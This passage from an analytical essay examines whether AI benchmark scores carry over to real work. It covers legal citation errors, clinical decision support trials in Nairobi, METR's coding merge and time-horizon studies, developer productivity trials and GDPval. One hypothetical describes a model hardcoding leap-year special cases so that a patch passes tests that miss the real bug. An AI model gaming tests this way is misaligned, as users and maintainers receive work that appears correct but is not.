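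The lawyers' 29% error rate shows that legal research without AI also produces mistakes. A nine-point difference on 200 questions is slightly more than chance would usually produce. The differences between the AI products are less reliable, because LawNext (2025) reported that all four scored within four points of each other, which chance could easily explain. According to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*, the AI products had trouble with questions that covered several jurisdictions or concerned specific citations, so a firm that does a lot of such work could see worse results.

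Vendors could also choose whether to appear in the results. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) noted that key companies were missing and that at least one major vendor took part but kept its results private. A vendor with a poor score has more reason to withhold it, so the products with published results may be better than the market as a whole.

More recent evidence suggests that newer models don't necessarily invent fewer citations. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations didn't fall consistently. GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, so current models may do better.

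Counting invented cases also misses some of the most troublesome errors. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that graders should ask whether the cited authority supports the claim in the relevant court and on the relevant date. A real case that a higher court has overruled would fail this test but pass one that only checks whether citations exist. This kind of error takes longer to detect, because the lawyer has to read the case and look for later decisions. Lawyers working to a deadline are therefore likely to miss more of these errors than invented cases, which a quick search can often expose.

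### Court cases over invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of court decisions worldwide involving AI-invented material. It covers decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, plus a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database held 712 cases in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). In October 2026, *Commit or Abstain?* cited a public tracker, apparently the same one, with 2,203 cases, including 1,264 from 2026.

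Some of the growth comes from finding older decisions. The October total includes 939 cases from before 2026, at least 200 more than the database held at the end of 2025. The count also varies by database. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library found 1,058 US cases in Charlotin's database, 889 on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw.

These totals can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. Vaquill AI counted 361 US entries involving lawyers in the database for 2026 up to 12 October. That would be 0.36% if lawyers had made 100,000 AI-assisted filings, but 0.0036% if they had made ten million. The number of errors is also uncertain, because the database can include only those that a court noticed and wrote about.

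The trend is equally hard to interpret. US entries involving lawyers rose about 15-fold, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. The error rate per filing could have stayed the same if the number of AI-assisted filings grew as much, and could have fallen if that number grew faster or if judges and opposing lawyers got better at spotting invented cases.

Comparisons between groups have the same problem. People representing themselves account for 885 of the US entries and lawyers for 587, but the database doesn't record how many AI-assisted filings each group made. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) classified 64% of 100 UK entries as involving people without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers. Lee, a barrister, warns that these shares don't establish which group makes more errors. The UK collection also includes suspected and disputed cases, so it isn't directly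 comparable with Charlotin's.

The cases show that specialised tools haven't solved the problem. Most US entries involving lawyers don't identify the tool, but 117 do, and roughly 30 to 40 of those name a product sold to lawyers. Many entries record several errors in a single filing, and some from April 2026 list nine invented cases. This is consistent with errors clustering when nobody checks, but a filing with nine invented cases is also more likely to be caught than a filing with one.

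### Experiments with deadlines

Few experiments have varied time pressure directly while people used AI advice. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) did so in pathology, where participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (agreeing with it completely), average reliance was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, based on 280 estimates in each condition. Participants' confidence hardly changed.

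More reliance isn't necessarily worse, because the advice may be good. Over-reliance means following advice when it is wrong, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) measured more directly. Participants under time pressure made worse use of the AI's advice, including more over-reliance, and their accuracy fell slightly.

The same experiment also raised the stakes by threatening participants with a loss of money. They spent 40% longer on their initial decision and 10% longer considering the AI's advice. According to the checking rule, higher stakes should lead to more checking, and the extra time is consistent with that. But their accuracy and their use of the advice got worse, and people can respond to a penalty by worrying longer without checking anything useful.

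When people see the AI's answer may matter too. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) predicts that time pressure will increase over-reliance when people see the AI's answer before forming their own. Its prediction is less confident for people who must answer first, because answering first slows them down and reduced over-reliance in earlier research. That delay may be hard to accept in a busy office.

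These experiments provide some evidence that deadlines increase over-reliance, but the effects they measured are modest. None of them involved lawyers preparing a real filing, where the deadline might be hours away and the penalty could affect a career.

### AI in busy clinics

The largest field evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi that handles more than 1,000 patient visits a day. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of the patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool called AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to review the clinician's notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for moderate concerns and a red pop-up for serious ones. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can overrule it.

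Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The study reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

In the study's main period, clinicians with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Together, these figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%.

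Some of the improvement may reflect better records rather than better care. The tool prompted clinicians to write longer notes, and the reviewing doctors judged the visits from those notes. Pairs of reviewing doctors agreed only moderately well on whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, which is another reason to value a separate trial.

Patients didn't report a clear benefit. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Treatment errors were more than ten times as common as reports of still feeling unwell, so most errors evidently didn't stop patients from recovering within about a week. Some errors, such as unnecessary antibiotics, may please patients. Those who received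 inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere than other patients (7.9% compared with 12.3%).

Training and workflow seem to have made a large difference. An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when clinicians asked for it, and they used it in about 60% of visits. The new version ran automatically, but in its first month it reduced treatment errors by only 4.3%, which could have been chance. Many clinicians were leaving serious (red) alerts unresolved, and the system was slow under heavy use. Penda sped it up, appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues, and told clinicians how their response to alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

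The study can't separate the effect of coaching from the effects of faster software and practice, because all three changed over the same period. But it shows that a test of GPT-4o on written cases would have missed much of what determined the result.

Visits also took longer with the AI tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. At those lengths, a clinician who spent eight hours a day with patients would complete about 29 visits with the tool and 37 without it. A clinic with a long queue would need to weigh the errors prevented against the patients it couldn't see, and a count of errors per visit leaves those patients out.

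*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a subsequent randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and measured treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, emergency care or a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

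After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the control group. The trial's designers had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could rule out a large benefit more confidently than a small one.

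Doctors again rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans better with AI. This time the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so it may be possible to use the tool without the longer visits seen in 2025.

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts considered 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts judged the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice justified only 28.4% of the time. Clinicians more often failed to act on good advice, so over-reliance was probably not the main problem in these clinics. The trial offered no extra incentives to use the advice.

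### Does AI help more or less under pressure?

Deadlines can expose weaknesses that an unhurried test hides, but hurried people may also gain the most from imperfect help. Both can be true at once, as these invented error rates for finished filings show:

| | Without AI | With AI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 5% | 3% | 2 points |
| Tight deadline | 20% | 12% | 8 points |

The error rate with AI is four times as high under a deadline, so the unhurried test is a poor guide to performance in use. But AI also prevents four times as many errors under the deadline. If hurried lawyers accepted enough invented cases to raise their error rate with AI from 12% to 25%, the tool would do harm in practice despite helping in the unhurried test.

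The Penda results somewhat support the more hopeful reading, because clinicians made many errors without AI and fewer with it. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping to catch an infant's heart defect that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. But neither Penda study varied how busy clinicians were. The 2026 trial found no sign that the tool's effect on treatment failure differed by time of day or day of the week, but with only 196 failures, it could easily have missed a difference.

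Each existing study covers only some of the four combinations of working with or without AI and with or without a tight deadline. The Vals test compares lawyers to AI products working alone, the Penda studies compare busy clinicians with and without AI, and the deadline experiments mainly compare people who all have AI advice. A law firm could cover all four combinations by giving its lawyers similar research tasks under each one. It would then need to count the errors left in the finished documents and weight an invented case more heavily than a wrong page number.

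## Does success on coding tests carry over to software work?

Software is one of the easiest kinds of real work to turn into a benchmark because a computer can check code by running it, whereas someone has to read a legal filing to find its errors. SWE-bench Verified, a widely cited coding benchmark, has 500 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source projects, which publish their code and accept changes from outsiders. Each issue comes with a fix that a developer wrote at the time and the project accepted.

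An attempt at an issue has four steps:

1. The model receives the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix.
2. The model writes a patch, which is a proposed change to the code.
3. The grader applies the patch and runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some check that the patch resolves the issue, and others check that older features still work.
4. The patch succeeds if it passes all the tests.

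Suppose an issue reports that a function miscounts the days between two dates in leap years. A model could add a special case for every leap year up to 2040. If the tests use only dates before 2040, the patch passes.

A maintainer would probably reject the patch. Maintainers look after a project and decide which patches to merge into the main version of the code. They check whether a patch solves the whole problem, including cases the tests miss, and whether it could break unrelated code. They also want it to be short and readable, follow the project's conventions, and include documentation and tests, because other developers will have to work with it for years.

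### Would maintainers merge the patches?

In March 2026, METR reported a study of how often maintainers would accept patches that pass the tests. Four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) reviewed 296 patches by AI models and 47 by people. The patches covered 95 issues, or 19% of the benchmark.

The AI patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The human patches were the original fixes for about half of the issues, which METR picked at random. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection.

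Of the 296 AI patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31 to check whether good patches were failing the tests. Those 31 patches covered 27 issues, and a valid patch had failed on only one of them. METR therefore assumed in its main results that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them in real life. Reviewers disagree about style, and these reviewers were looking at old issues without the automatic checks they normally see. METR treated 68% as full marks and adjusted the AI results to match:

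adjusted acceptance rate = acceptance rate ÷ 0.68

With this adjustment, the average score from the tests was 24.2 percentage points higher than the score from the maintainers. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply these averages across the five models:

| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the adjustment | 58% | 23% | 35 points |
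| With the adjustment | 58% | 33% | 24 points |

The adjusted figures are better for comparing AI patches with human ones, because the same strict reviewers judged both. They imply that about two in five patches that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge, which METR describes as roughly half. The unadjusted figures show how many patches these reviewers accepted.

The adjustment is based on a small sample of 47 human patches. The 95% confidence interval for their acceptance rate is about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 29 points. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

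Dividing by 0.68 corrects for good patches that maintainers reject, but not for bad patches they accept. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, only about 51% of the AI patches that passed the tests would be good, compared with 58% under METR's method.

The gap remains large under a more lenient standard. The maintainers rated each patch's progress towards being mergeable, and about 85% of the human patches scored at least 80%. When METR counted AI patches above 80% as successes, the unadjusted gap was 23.8 points. Maintainers being picky about final details therefore can't explain most of the difference.

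### Why maintainers rejected patches

Some rejected patches didn't properly fix the issue or broke other code. Ideally, the tests would have caught these faults, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro found similar gaps in that benchmark's tests. Other patches worked but were too long or ignored the project's standards. Tests of the code's behaviour can't detect these problems.

The reasons for rejecting patches show differences between models that don't appear in the test scores. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost equal scores, with 61 and 63 patches passing the tests, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers accepted barely rose, but many failures became less serious, because patches that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality.

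Whether the gap is growing is less clear. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The difference fell to 4.1 points when METR included only models that had led the benchmark at release, and it reversed for scikit-learn. METR calls this evidence weak. The evidence that a gap exists is much more reliable, since the gap appeared in all three projects.

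The biggest limitation is that the models had one attempt and no feedback. A developer whose patch needs changes normally gets comments and tries again. The human patches were the final versions that projects had merged, so METR compared the models' first submissions with finished human work. METR says that the results don't show that models are incapable of writing mergeable patches, and that better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old.

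In METR's *Research Update*, an earlier study of 18 issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 patches METR reviewed was ready to merge. METR estimated that the passing patches would need another 26 minutes of work on average, while the original maintainers had averaged 1.3 hours per issue.

### Time horizons

A pass rate doesn't show how large a job a model can handle. METR's time horizon measures this by comparing success on each task with the time a skilled person needs for it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve:

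chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%.

If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model has a 75% chance of completing a two-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is only about 1.2 hours. These numbers are close to METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 from March 2026.

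A 12-hour horizon means that a model succeeds, on average, at about half of the tasks that take people 12 hours. It isn't how long the model can work alone, since models usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would help only with the mixed group.

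METR's human times may also overstate how long a task takes someone who knows the project, because its testers were skilled but new to each task. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites METR's own finding that engineers working on their own code were 5 to 18 times as fast as these testers. A five-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take such an engineer between 17 minutes and an hour.

Witkin also criticises METR for using few testers and paying them by the hour, which rewards slow work, although METR offered bonuses for speed. The usual reply is that if every human completion time is too long by the same factor, the horizons will be wrong but their growth rate will be right. Witkin objects that the error may be larger for long tasks, where specialist knowledge could save more time. In that case the growth rate would be wrong too.

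ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested part of this disagreement by adding uncertainty about the human times to METR's calculation. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR's better testers had taken the harder tasks, which could affect the growth rate. So the growth rate looks more robust than any single model's horizon, but Witkin's objection is only partly resolved.

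### Messy tasks

METR's original tasks were cleaner than most real work. "Make this function pass these checks" is clean, while "The site slows down on Mondays, so find out why without taking it offline" is messy because the cause is unknown, the system keeps changing, and a mistake could affect customers.

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, scored tasks on 16 "messiness" factors to study how their tests differ from real software work. They noted that few tasks penalized a single mistake or required careful use of a limited resource. None involved coordinating or competing with others, and the environment usually stayed the same unless the model changed it. Every task also had to be scored automatically, which limited how open-ended the tasks could be.

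Models did worse on messier tasks. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that this should have been METR's main result. But those models date from early 2025 or earlier, and their low success rate could partly reflect the length of the messier tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that performance improved at a similar rate on both halves, which suggests that messiness delays success rather than preventing it, at least within the range they tested. Even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so the result may not extend to work that only a person can judge.

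The choice of tasks also makes the horizons imprecise. METR's 2026 analysis of its modelling choices covers a set of about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. If the long tasks happen to suit a model, its horizon goes up. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was about 12 hours on the full set, but about 7 hours when METR dropped the tasks that were publicly available. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. METR considers task choice the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction.

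The range was even wider for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), because few tasks were hard enough to test it. These intervals show how much the estimate could vary with a different sample of similar tasks, but not with a different kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks, partly because models had trouble seeing what was on the screen.

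Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not be equally difficult either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

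METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. He also reports that the length of task they can complete is doubling every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year.

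Progress has been faster than some well-informed forecasts predicted. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, roughly a working week.

Models did worse on the new tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but both lack the automatic checks that make coding easy to practise and grade.

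### Do developers finish sooner with AI?

A time horizon describes a model working alone, so it can't show how much time a developer saves. METR's best-known attempt to measure this directly used data from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%).

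*METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) points out that the developers themselves thought AI had made them faster. That is a good reason to be wary of surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

The leading models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, so the slowdown surprised many experts, including METR. One partial explanation, from the merge study, is that many patches that pass the tests still need work. But the tools in the 2025 trial are now long out of date, so its result is weak evidence about current ones.

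METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. The results pointed towards a speed-up, but both confidence intervals include no change:

| | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| New developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

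METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI saves 4% of the time on seven of them and 50% on the other three, so the average saving is about 18%. If the developer leaves those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 4%.

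That example may exaggerate the bias. The survey counted developers who held back at least one task, not how many tasks they held back, and METR thinks most tasks still reached the trial. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse, because developers had less reason to accept work they disliked.

Unfinished tasks could bias the result in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that METR assigned them to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers gave up on the longest ones, the finished tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was.

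METR therefore regards its estimates as a likely lower bound on the true speed-up for these developers. Other problems could affect the result in either direction. Some developers said the quality of their work differed with AI, so the time saved might come with better or worse code. Some also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to say how long the original task took.

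METR's ideas for future trials include giving developers a fixed set of tasks. That would stop developers from holding back the tasks where AI helps most, but the researchers would then have to choose a realistic mix of tasks. Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none, although those who most dislike working without AI might still refuse to take part.

### Tasks that people hand to agents

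Companies can avoid some of these problems by recording what happens when staff give real work to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, does this for the company's own researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
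|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The results also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

The denominator is the number of tasks researchers chose to hand to the agent. It leaves out tasks they kept for themselves, perhaps because they expected the agent to fail or because explaining them would have taken too long. The 46% therefore isn't an estimate of how much of a researcher's work an agent could do.

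Changes in which tasks people give an AI agent can hide progress. Suppose researchers have 40 simple tasks, on which an agent succeeds 60% of the time, and 60 difficult ones, on which it succeeds 10% of the time. If they give it only the simple tasks, it completes 24 of 40. If they grow more confident and give it all the tasks, it completes 30 of 100. Its success rate falls from 60% to 30%, even though the agent is no worse and completes six more tasks.

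A change in the mix can also raise the average, as it did for the customer-service office. If researchers handed over only monitoring and serving code, and monitoring grew from 20% to 50% of the tasks, the success rate would rise from about 36% to 52%.

OpenAI's figures probably reflect some real improvement, because success rose in both time bands. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* post (September 2026) also reports that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. But tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty, so the rise from 23% to 46% could be larger or smaller than the improvement on a fixed set of tasks.

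### Why two horizons can differ so much

METR's formula can turn OpenAI's figures into a rough time horizon. If the typical task is near the middle of its band, the 50% horizon was about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours, 18 times the October horizon.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at an 80% success rate. Horizons estimated from METR's results were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Naam concludes that influential AI forecasts greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete.

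The comparison shows that a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean agents can do a week of a researcher's work. But the two measures may use different kinds of hours. METR times people who are new to a task. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who know the company's code, the same task would count as fewer hours on OpenAI's scale. METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast as its testers on code the engineers knew, so this difference could explain much or even all of the gap. That range comes from a small comparison, though, and may not apply to research.

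Messier tasks probably explain some of the gap too. OpenAI's researchers may give an agent a short instruction that relies on months of shared work, while METR writes its tasks so that an outsider can do them.

The time horizon measured in real use can be much longer or much shorter than on a benchmark, depending partly on whether human help counts. Anthropic's 19-hour horizon for consumer use was far longer than METR's benchmark figure, partly because users could correct the model along the way. OpenAI, by contrast, counted only tasks that agents completed without help.

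### When an imperfect patch still saves time

Test scores overstate how much finished work a model produces, since maintainers reject many patches that pass the tests. But a model can do more with supervision than its score from a single attempt indicates. A rejected patch may need only a shorter function and a note in the documentation, and an agent might make both changes after one comment from a reviewer.

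Whether an agent saves time depends on how long people spend checking and redoing its work. Suppose a developer needs 60 minutes to write a fix, and 40% of an agent's patches are good enough to merge. The developer reviews each patch and writes the fix from scratch if the patch isn't good enough.

| | Average time per fix |
|---|---|
| The developer writes every fix | 60 minutes |
| Reviewing a patch takes 15 minutes | 51 minutes |
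| Reviewing a patch takes 30 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Reviewing takes 15 minutes, and 10 more minutes of feedback rescues half of the bad patches | 39 minutes |

The same agent saves 15% of the developer's time with a quick review, costs 10% more with a slow one and saves 35% with a round of feedback. Without feedback, it saves time only if

share of patches good enough to merge > time to review ÷ time to write the fix

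If each review takes 30 minutes, half of the patches would have to be good enough to merge for the agent to break even on developer time. This could help explain how agents slowed down experienced developers in 2025 while passing around half of the tests. Developers who know a project well can write a fix quickly themselves, and they may be strict about what they accept.

Some evidence suggests that agents can do much more than a single score indicates. On METR's 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once but only four reliably. As with pass@k and pass^k, the first count is more relevant if a developer checks the results, and the second if the agent works unattended. Cotra also notes that agents had built a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. Both have detailed specifications, so they show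 what agents can do on long, clean tasks rather than messy ones.

Another sign is the amount of code companies now produce. Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Starting from that figure, Kwa (2026), lead author on METR's time horizon paper, estimates that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, although others at METR disagree.

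The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If agents write twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase represents only four times as much functionality. This is plausible, because maintainers in METR's merge study rejected some patches for being too long. But Anthropic's staff chose to merge this code, which is a stricter standard than passing tests.

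METR suggests comparing how long agents and people take to produce a finished patch. Researchers could count the minutes people spend writing instructions, reviewing and correcting, and divide the total by the number of patches merged. An agent that needs three rounds of comments would get credit for its final patch, but the time people spent on those comments would count against it.

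## How are realistic sets of work tasks built, and what do they show?

Open-source software projects keep much of what an evaluator needs, including the original request, the finished work and tests to run on a new attempt. Records of most office work are less complete. To test whether a model can draw up a floor plan or write a compliance report, evaluators have to collect the requests, the files and a professional's version, and pay people to compare the results.

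### Seven steps

Suppose the customer-service office wants a task set of its own. It would need to:

1. Define the population of work that the result should describe, such as every request its staff handled last year. For larger fields, this is a project in itself. When Epoch AI tried to map the work of AI research, its first version had more than sixty tasks in six categories.
2. Choose a sampling frame. The office's log of written requests is convenient, but it leaves out phone calls.
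3. Draw tasks at random, and record how many real requests each one stands for.
4. Package each task with the instructions and files that the employee had at the time. Customers' names have to come out, and so does anything that the employee learned only later.
5. Obtain a human result, along with the time and money it took.
6. Set the acceptance standard before any model runs. It might be that a supervisor would send the reply unchanged.
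7. Audit the tasks for missing files and impossible instructions, and replace them as the work changes or the answers leak.

The third step lets an evaluator test rare but important work without distorting the score. If 100 of the office's 10,000 yearly requests threaten legal action, a random draw of 200 would include only about two of them. The office could instead draw 30 of the threats and 200 of the other 9,900 requests. Each threat would then represent about 3.3 real requests, and each of the others 49.5. If a model passed 15 of the 30 threats and 160 of the 200 others, its unweighted score would be 76%, but its weighted score would be 80%.

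None of the three task sets below is a random sample. Their makers asked professionals to supply or write tasks, or chose tasks from their own work, so the usual margins of error cover only part of the uncertainty about the wider population of tasks.

### GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval by taking the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and picking the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists five occupations for every sector except retail trade, which has four. Workers in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

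To decide which occupations were digital enough for GDPval, the researchers had GPT-4o classify the tasks in the US government's database of occupations. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by measures such as importance and frequency, needed no physical work. Registered nurses qualified, but their GDPval tasks can cover only work such as a written care plan, not the physical part of the job. A high score on those tasks would therefore be little evidence of how well a model could do most of a nurse's work. The list of occupations includes no teachers.

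OpenAI then recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable (the finished work). The writers matched their tasks to the government database to spread them across each occupation's activities. Every task went through at least three human reviews. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and OpenAI published five per occupation as a "gold" subset of 220. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

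Having the same number of tasks for each occupation makes the set broad, but it also gives a concierge's work as much weight as a lawyer's. A law firm would want to look at the lawyers' tasks alone, but the public subset has only five, so the standard error of a success rate on them can be as high as 22 percentage points.

Experts from the same occupation compared each model's deliverable with the human one without being told which was which. Some of the models' deliverables still contained clues to their source. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes and that Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

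Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, in September 2025. Graders rated 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the human's. OpenAI described the best models as approaching the quality of experts, which is fair, but a model equal to the experts would score above 50% on this measure because ties count. If two equally good workers tied in a fifth of comparisons, each would win 40% and so win or tie 60%.

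Claude's losses came most often from not fully following the instructions, while GPT-5's came mainly from formatting. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. A prompt telling the model to check its work and look at the rendered pages removed the squares and, with some changes to the scaffold, raised GPT-5's win rate by about five points. Some of the losses GDPval recorded in 2025 therefore came from errors that a user could fix with better instructions.

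OpenAI also reported that models finished the tasks roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts, but this counts only the time and cost of running the model, not of checking its work. Graders needed more than an hour per comparison. If a professional spends an hour reviewing each draft of a seven-hour task, and redoes the task unless the draft is as good as a person's, which happens 47.6% of the time, the average is about 4.7 hours per task. That is still a large saving, about a third of the time.

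GDPval leaves out physical work, tasks that need personal data or a company's own software, tasks that depend on knowledge nobody has written down, and anything that requires talking to another person. The customer-service tasks, for example, don't include a customer who can reply. Each task is a single request, so the score doesn't cover revising a draft after a client's comments. The request also comes with full context, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut that context.

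Claude Opus 4.1 is more than a year old and far behind the best current models, so its 47.6% reflects AI performance in autumn 2025. Later scores also need some care, because OpenAI found that it could raise an experimental version of GPT-5's performance on GDPval with further training, and anyone can now download the 220 gold tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues say that the measure has no upper limit because stronger models can replace the human baseline. That would keep the ranking informative, but the score would no longer show how AI compares with professionals.

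### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index started with 550 finished projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. Filtering for completeness, quality and whether someone else could reproduce the work left 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Because clients had already commissioned the work, each project came with a real brief, a professional's deliverable, and the freelancer's own figures for time and cost.

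In one project, a client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone swapped for a marquise cut, plus realistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold. In another, the client wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, timed to a recorded voiceover. The median project took its freelancer 11.5 hours, and a few very long ones raise the mean to 28.9 hours.

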